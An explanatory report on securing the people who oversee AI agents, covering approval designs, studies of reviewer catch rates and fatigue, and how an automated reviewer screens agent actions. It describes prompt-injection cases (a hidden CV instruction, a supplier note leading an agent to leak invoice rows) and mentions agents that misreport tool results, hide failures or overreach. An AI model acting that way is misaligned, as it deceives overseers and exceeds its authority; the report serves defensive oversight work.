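# Securing the people who oversee AI agents: practices for governance and security operations teams

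## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and who does it?

Human oversight of AI agents means approving, watching and, when necessary, stopping what they do on an organisation's systems. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or command lines. Organisations use agents to write code, install updates, answer support tickets and handle purchasing, and they rely on people to catch actions that should not go ahead. Those people can be tired, misinformed, pressured or impersonated. An attacker who wants an agent to do harm may find it easier to get past them than the software, so securing an agent includes securing whoever oversees it.

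*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically someone with the authority to influence the system's behavior or its effects. This definition covers both the clerk who clicks "approve" and the analyst who watches a dashboard overnight.

### Agents and chatbots

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government cyber security agencies, defines an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The model is usually a large language model, the text-predicting kind behind chatbots, and it is connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and planning components. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure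 Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May.

A chatbot produces text or images for a person to use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to update a supplier's record still has to make the change themselves, whereas an agent with a login to the accounts system can make it for them.

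*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a chatbot gives one output per query, while an agent works through many steps and generates them faster than a person can meaningfully review. Checking the final result does not reliably reveal an error made along the way, and by then the damage may be permanent. Testing beforehand is also limited, because agents are useful for tasks whose steps nobody has specified, so nobody can list every sequence an agent might follow. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run. Theirs is a position paper, and much of it argues that current products make this supervision harder than necessary, but the need for supervision during a run applies even to a well-designed product.

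### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. People use the two phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them more sharply, by what happens when the person does nothing. A process with a human in the loop produces no result until the person acts, while one with a human on the loop continues as it was unless the person redirects it.

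In an inbox, a veto window is easy to mistake for an approval request, in which a person is asked to approve an agent's proposed action. If a message reads "this change takes effect in 24 hours unless you object" and the recipient is on holiday and doesn't reply, the change goes through.

Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop work by timing. A person can watch the agent live and step in, read its logs each week, or set limits in advance on what it may do. Reading the logs corrects future behaviour but not the action already taken. Baum and Laux think advance limits may remain workable when agents act too fast for live monitoring or log review.

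Official advice includes both arrangements. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for agentic AI in government gives the on-the-loop model as an example of suitable oversight and calls for logs that people can review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, meaning actions where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. The same agent can have both kinds of oversight. For example, a person might monitor it as it sends delivery reminders but have to approve any action involving money.

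### Least privilege and prompt injection

The harm an agent can do depends first on its access. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe ordinary violations of this principle, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, or an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

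Access matters more for agents than for most software because outsiders can sometimes steer them. One way is prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, which the model follows. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Developers can fix SQL injection at its root because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it, and he thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent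 prompt injection.

He therefore recommends limiting what a successful injection could achieve. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads email from strangers should have no more power than the organisation would give a stranger. Few useful purchasing agents could fully meet that standard, which is one reason organisations have a person review an agent's purchases before payment.

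### The people involved

The reviewer decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. Most reviewers work in business teams such as accounts, personnel or customer service, and reviewing is seldom their whole job. The reviewer is often also the agent's user. Mitchell and colleagues stress that this double role is awkward because the same person wants the task finished and has to find reasons to stop it.

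Policy and governance staff decide which actions need a person's approval and who is accountable for mistakes. Information-security staff look after the oversight system, meaning the software, rules and records through which people approve, watch and stop agents. They control the agents' access and protect the reviewers' accounts.

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts watch other departments' agents for signs of trouble and also use agents of their own, for instance to sort the day's alerts. An analyst may be on the loop for the purchasing agent and in the loop for the alert-sorting one within the same hour. Baum and Laux treat this doubling of roles as a problem for designers to solve, rather than leaving individuals to keep the roles apart.

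### A supplier changes its bank details

In this invented example, a manufacturer runs a procurement agent that reads the purchasing mailbox, matches invoices to orders and prepares updates to supplier records. A packaging firm the company has used for years emails to say it has changed banks and to ask that future payments go to a new account. The agent finds the supplier's record and drafts the change.

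The agent's login allows it only to read records and draft changes, and the accounts system holds any draft change to bank details until a designated person in accounts payable approves it. Governance staff wrote that rule, and security staff built it into the accounts system, where the agent cannot alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

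The reviewer opens the approval request. She sees the old and new account numbers side by side, the original email with the sender's full address, and the next payment, £64,000 due on Friday. The screen also shows that nobody has yet confirmed the change with the supplier, and it includes a short explanation generated by the agent. She can approve, reject or hold the request.

She has good reason to be slow about it. Changed bank details are common in business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted contact, or takes over that contact's mailbox, to redirect money. The IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts losses from this type of fraud in 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* advises verifying any change of account number with the person who requests it, but taken too literally, this could mean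 checking with the criminal. *Beware business email compromise scams*, from Western Australia's Small Business Development Corporation, advises calling the supplier on its official contact details, never on those in the message, because the supplier's own email account may have been hacked.

The reviewer calls the supplier on the telephone number already on file. The supplier's bookkeeper confirms the new account and reads back its number, and the reviewer approves.

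The accounts system then writes the new account number to the record exactly as she saw it. If anyone had edited the draft in the meantime, her approval would have lapsed. A log records her name, the time, the request as it appeared on her screen, her note of the call, and both account numbers. The agent cannot edit the log.

Finally, the change can be reversed. The system keeps the old details, and the company waits two full working days before it pays into any new account, so until Friday anyone in accounts payable who has doubts can restore the old number without losing any money. Restoring it is just as easy after the £64,000 has left, but nearly useless because the money is already in someone else's account.

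### Four ways it can fail

If the email was a fraud, the arrangement above can still let it through in four ways. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Three of the four failures each violate one of these conditions fairly directly, but the one about identity fits less neatly.

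A reviewer who has approved thirty-nine harmless requests in a morning may approve the fortieth without looking closely. This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". That is a little too strong, since the click at least leaves a name in the log, but it would not have saved the £64,000. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control, and they give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Carelessness is therefore the wrong diagnosis. How often real reviewers miss a harmful action has to be measured.

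The approval may come from the wrong party. Somebody who has stolen the reviewer's password may approve the change in her name, or a badly configured program may approve it with no person present. In either case, the log looks the same as it would after a genuine approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, also with a procurement agent, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's excessive access, and approves payments while the audit logs appear legitimate. An organisation has to know who its overseer was before it can apply Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which include the "fitting intentions" that an impostor lacks.

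The right person may also look carefully and still be misled. The email may come from the supplier's real, hacked mailbox. Hidden text in an attachment may lead the agent to report that a colleague has already confirmed the change by telephone. The reviewer can be misled even without an attacker. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes misreport what their tools returned or produce reports that conceal failures. Checking the screen more closely helps little when everything on it comes from the same false source. The call works because it brings in information that neither the email's sender nor the agent supplied.

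Last, the reviewer may see the fraud and be unable to stop it. Her manager may insist that the supplier be paid today, or "reject" may only return the draft to the agent, which resubmits it until a colleague approves it. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", and one of their examples is a stop button that does not work. The reviewer is also unable to stop an irreversible action if the agent asks her only after taking it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes this as notification rather than control.

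The remedy depends largely on which of these has happened. Fewer requests and more rest would help a tired reviewer but do nothing about a stolen password. A stronger login keeps out an impostor, but a misled reviewer will still log in and approve the fraudulent request, believing it is legitimate.

### What the six agencies warn about

The joint guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and in particular for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five groups:

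- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up. A system might check permissions once at start-up and go on relying on that answer long after it should have expired.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways or that attackers manipulate. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates mean reboots.
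- Structural risks follow from connecting many agents and tools, so that one component's false output becomes the next one's accepted fact.
- Accountability risks appear afterwards, when scattered logs and long chains of delegation make it hard to establish what caused an action or who is responsible.

None of the five groups of risks is about the reviewer, who could be tired, impersonated or deceived. The agencies treat human approval chiefly as a safeguard against other risks, though they observe that agents can outpace human monitoring and advise operators to test whether an agent can get around human approval.

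Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist before automating it. The low-risk limit seems inconsistent with their remark that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and with their detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would not take. They partly resolve this with a design recommendation that human control should prevent an agent cleared for low-risk tasks from moving on its own into riskier ones. On that reading, the procurement agent may sort invoices and draft updates, but a reviewer must approve any change to where the money goes, because that is no longer low-risk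 work.

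## How often do reviewers catch a harmful action?

Requiring a person to approve every change of bank details protects the company only if that person notices when something is wrong. Reviewers' catch rate, the share of harmful actions they stop, is hard to measure in ordinary work because harmful requests are rare and the ones that get through may go unnoticed for weeks. The recent measurements come from programming, where developers approve agents' commands and review their code, so they may not hold for an accounts department.

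### What an approval rate can show

Approvals are much easier to count than the harmful actions reviewers catch. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the requests they see in Claude Code, its coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it acts on a developer's computer. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

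That concession matters a good deal. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. Someone who reads nothing approves all 1,000. Every reviewer who never rejects a harmless request falls somewhere in that single percentage point (the fractions are averages over many such batches):

| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that pass | Approval rate |
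|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 99.95% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 99.85% |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 99.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 99.1% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 99% |

A reviewer who approves 97% of 1,000 requests rejects thirty. If ten of the requests were harmful, those thirty rejections could include all ten or none of them. The approval rate is informative only if the organisation knows from some other source how many requests should have been rejected. If fifty were harmful, for example, at least twenty got past the reviewer.

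Even if reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, the chance that they miss at least one out of ten is about 65%, assuming the misses are independent. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on the harm a missed request would do, which could range from deleting a scratch file to making a £64,000 payment.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single action. So users are quite willing to refuse. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so attention can't explain the whole gap.

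### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure a catch rate directly, researchers have to plant a harmful request and record what the reviewer does. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

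The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. At that rate, eight or nine of the ten harmful requests in the example would pass. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a program that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943, and 110 commands would still have passed. These results suggest that a person adds little as a backstop, although people might look for different things if they knew a program had already checked.

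The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points rather than one person getting tired. Anthropic does not say how many testers reached fifty requests.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It announced in the article that automated review would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, and the comparison favours automated review. Testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them more careless than a developer with real files at stake, but they knew they were being evaluated, and the harmful commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands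 the testers or the automated reviewer blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every harmful command.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people in general catch harmful actions. But even if the true rate were four times as high, nearly half of harmful commands would still go through, so routine clicking would not be safe.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the gap is only weak evidence that automated review catches more harm. Automated reviewers also miss harmful actions, especially when a request is ambiguous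 (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Reviewers over seven months

A fall within one session might disappear after a night's sleep. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change. They studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. A reviewer can approve one, ask for changes or just comment. The data covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in all over seven months of 2025.

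Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The change looks smaller when the reviews are split into halves, with approvals rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

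The evidence suggests that these reviewers did not become more lenient about everything. In the same projects, approvals of pull requests written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The agents' later work also changed no fewer lines, although that is a crude measure of how hard something is to review.

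A more serious possibility is that the agents' code improved. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the comparison with human code cannot rule this out, because better agents would also raise approvals for agents alone. However, when Yu and colleagues separated each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, they found that approvals rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. Reviewers who had dealt with several agents also showed similar rises for three of them (the fourth had too few cases to say much). These findings count against the explanation that updates raised everybody's approvals at once. But the code could still have improved as each reviewer gained experience, because some reviewers presumably also give the agents their tasks and may learn to give clearer ones. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and say they cannot rule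 out that reviewers' growing trust was justified.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes both waiting and reading time, and Yu and colleagues think that requests waited longer while reviewers spent less time reading them. As evidence, they point to a 22% drop in comments on particular lines of code, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Comments fell most among the people whose approvals rose most.

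But good code also attracts fewer comments, so the decline could mean either that reviewers missed more faults or that the code had fewer. The study establishes only that reviewers' behaviour changed.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers who miss a problem mostly do not feel unsure about it. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed some automatic checks, and in two it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks did not reveal. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

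Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect.

The reviewers did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing it with a refund would show the error at once, but even a careful test with a cancelled charge would miss it. The reviewer in accounts payable could make the same mistake by carefully checking the supplier's name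 and the invoice total when the fraud is in the account number.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. The overall resolution rate of 39% also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem to deserve much effort.

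### Why people stop reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about approval requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many requests to go through.

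This is partly how reviewers ration their attention. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and three interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. This approach is sensible as long as harmful requests look risky.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% nevertheless often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. This may be because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make people review actions closely.

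Habituation is part of the reason reviewers miss harmful actions. People respond less and less to a signal that recurs without consequence, and Salerno and colleagues compare approval requests with web browser security warnings, which people also learn to dismiss. Automation bias can affect even the first request. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. This applies to approval requests because they nearly always show the agent's proposal first.

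Sometimes even careful reading would not reveal a harmful action, because the request does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the setup script, which the reviewer does not see. The reports come from people who had a problem and wrote about it, so they show how review fails but not how often.

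### Rare targets

Harmful requests are also hard to catch because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this with searches like those for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the account of the experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the 1,000-request example, one in a hundred requests is also harmful, so a 30% miss rate would let three of the ten harmful actions pass.

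Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found that specialists in reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers under ordinary clinical conditions, but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The miss rate can be far higher when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

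Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, suggest that when targets are rare, people can generally still tell them from harmless items, but come to demand more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people adapt to rare targets by answering faster, and that many of the resulting misses are easy to prevent. Later researchers have been less hopeful, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran an experiment with 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

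It is uncertain how far this carries over to approval requests, because reading a command or a supplier's email differs from scanning an image. Caruso and colleagues also describe several experiments in which the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Reviewers of an agent's actions get patchier feedback, since little happens after a harmless approval and a mistake may surface weeks later. The 7% and 30% figures therefore show that rarity alone can matter a great deal, but they do not predict any particular reviewer's miss rate.

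### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that attention lapses. Someone who supervises an agent does less of the underlying work, gets out of practice, loses track of what is going on, and so becomes worse at judging the agent just as the agent takes on more. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it as an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research on skill loss in other automated work, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays using language models. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise.

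The newer evidence supports parts of this. The fall in Anthropic's test almost certainly reflects declining attention, since nobody forgets what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose over months, which could reflect a loss of skill but could also reflect better code. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who were better at Python resolved more silent defects, from 16.7% among beginners to 57.1% among advanced programmers, which supports the premise that an overseer needs to know the work. But they found no association between experience with AI agents and success. If using agents wore down judgement quickly, the more experienced users should have done worse, though with only 36 participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

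Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, so more automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped paying attention. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

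None of these studies properly tested the claim. That would require planting comparable harmful actions for the same reviewers to find over many months, and comparing those reviewers with colleagues who still did the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired person's quick "yes" counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. They do not claim to have observed this. The loop depends on developers treating approval as a sign that someone checked the action and found it correct, which a 97% approval rate cannot establish.

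## How should approvals be arranged so that review stays careful?

An organisation can choose what a reviewer sees, even though it can't do much about how long she stays attentive. If a procurement agent takes 300 small actions a day, she could review all 300, approve a plan each morning, or review only the few that change where money goes. Five approval designs are common, and many products combine several.

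| Design | What goes in | Who decides | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each action, one at a time | A person | Requests pile up, and one step can look harmless when the whole task is not |
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | A person, once | The agent meets something the plan did not foresee |
| Standing rules | The type of action, matched to "allow", "ask" or "never" | Whoever wrote the rules | Broad rules let too much through, and "ask" rules settle nothing |
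| Sandboxing | Only requests to reach outside a sealed-off area | The boundary, with a person for exceptions | Useful work often needs live systems |
| Automated reviewer | Actions that no rule settles | A program, with a person for selected cases | The program misjudges what the user wanted, and nobody sees the error |

Even careful review of every action can let a harmful one through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer could read every word of the request and still approve it.

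A plan at least shows the whole task at once. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for Claude Code, the agent can propose changes in planning mode but normally can't edit anything until the user accepts the plan. The user then chooses whether to check each edit or leave that to an automated reviewer, so plan approval still needs to be combined with another way to review the edits themselves. Plans also go out of date. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent that ran into obstacles its plan hadn't covered, and some users changed their own goals partway through. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, but that doesn't show they caught more errors.

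In a sandbox, the procurement agent could match invoices against a copy of the supplier records without asking for approval, but it couldn't pay anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

For standing rules, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then permissions, and sending the rest to a person. Deciding which actions belong in each group is a job for governance staff. People who write rules to escape approval requests tend to write broad ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It gives figures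 of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow a general-purpose program such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

### Three designs compared

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* directly compares three of these designs. It does not cover plan approval or sandboxing, so the case for those two rests more on reasoning and experience with products.

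The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what anyone had asked for. The assistant asked to call the airport, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

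One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, an automated reviewer (an AI model) approved eight actions and sent ten to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. All three groups read the same plain descriptions of the actions.

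| | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a request appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions through, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't just refusing everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. In the original randomly assigned sample, the gap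 between standing rules and per-action approval was 25 points, though only 16 of those participants had written rules.

The rules were weak largely because people chose not to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead. Private information is the clearest example. Both actions in that category were overreach, and a "never" rule would have stopped them without interfering with the day's tasks. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests that followed.

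That explains why the rules did little good, but not why they did worse than having no rules. An "ask" rule should put a person in roughly the same position as the first group, yet the rule-writers approved far more of the requests they saw. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, which would raise the approval rate among the requests that remained. This can be at most part of the explanation, because even counting the actions that the rules settled, 60% of overreach in the rules group went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan's experiment could not identify the cause. People may have felt they had already taken a precaution by writing the rules, but this is a guess. Participants reported high control under all three designs.

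Choosing "never" for everything would also cause problems, since "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions. Yan suggests that software could turn a pattern of approvals into a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one particular person, if the user confirms it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than preference. The two recommendations are compatible if the software asks for confirmation separately, at a quiet moment, and states exactly what the new rule would allow. Neither recommendation has been tested in that form.

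### Why these reviewers blocked more than the coding testers

People who approved every action in this experiment blocked 59.6% of overreach, while the paid testers in Anthropic's coding study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Nobody has given the same people both tests, so any explanation for the gap is an inference, but several differences between the studies suggest the same one.

The wording was much easier to judge, because "Read your private messages" needs no technical knowledge, whereas even a programmer may not understand what a command will do. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, while each coding tester met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The session was too short to tire the participants much, and supervising was their only job. They had also answered questions beforehand about whether an assistant should do things like read private messages unasked, which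 probably made them more watchful.

The two percentages also measure different things. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, but some of the overreach was arguably welcome. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group allowed the call to the airport, and probably not all of them were careless. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The comparison suggests that people review better when requests are few and easy to understand, but it can't be used to predict an accounts department's catch rate.

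### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

The automated reviewer in Claude Code, which the company calls auto mode, checks actions in a fixed order. Anthropic lists some exceptions, but the main steps are these:

1. The user's own rules apply. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings it to a person, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends the very broad "allow" rules, such as those for any Python program.
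2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder generally go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.
3. Everything else goes to a second AI model, which allows or blocks the action before it runs.

At an earlier stage of the product, Anthropic described the second model as working in two passes. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower check with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both passes together blocked only 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the quick check to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true figure for both passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

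The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the second model to approve an action, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could hide instructions there. These removals can also hide where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

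When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person starts receiving approval requests again. Approving the requested action turns auto mode back on. In an unattended run, nobody is available to approve it. Anthropic earlier wrote that the run stops at that point, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. If the check returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

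Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything. Auto mode enforces the limit only while the message remains in the conversation, so the limit can be lost when a long conversation is compressed. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule.

### Should a program do the reviewing?

The strongest evidence for automated reviewers is the same coding study, where the program caught 89% of the dangerous commands and was not subject to fatigue. An automated reviewer also leaves people fewer requests, so they can spend longer on each. In Yan's experiment, the model escalated all seven overreach actions and only three of the 11 required ones. Participants approved 46% of the escalated overreach actions.

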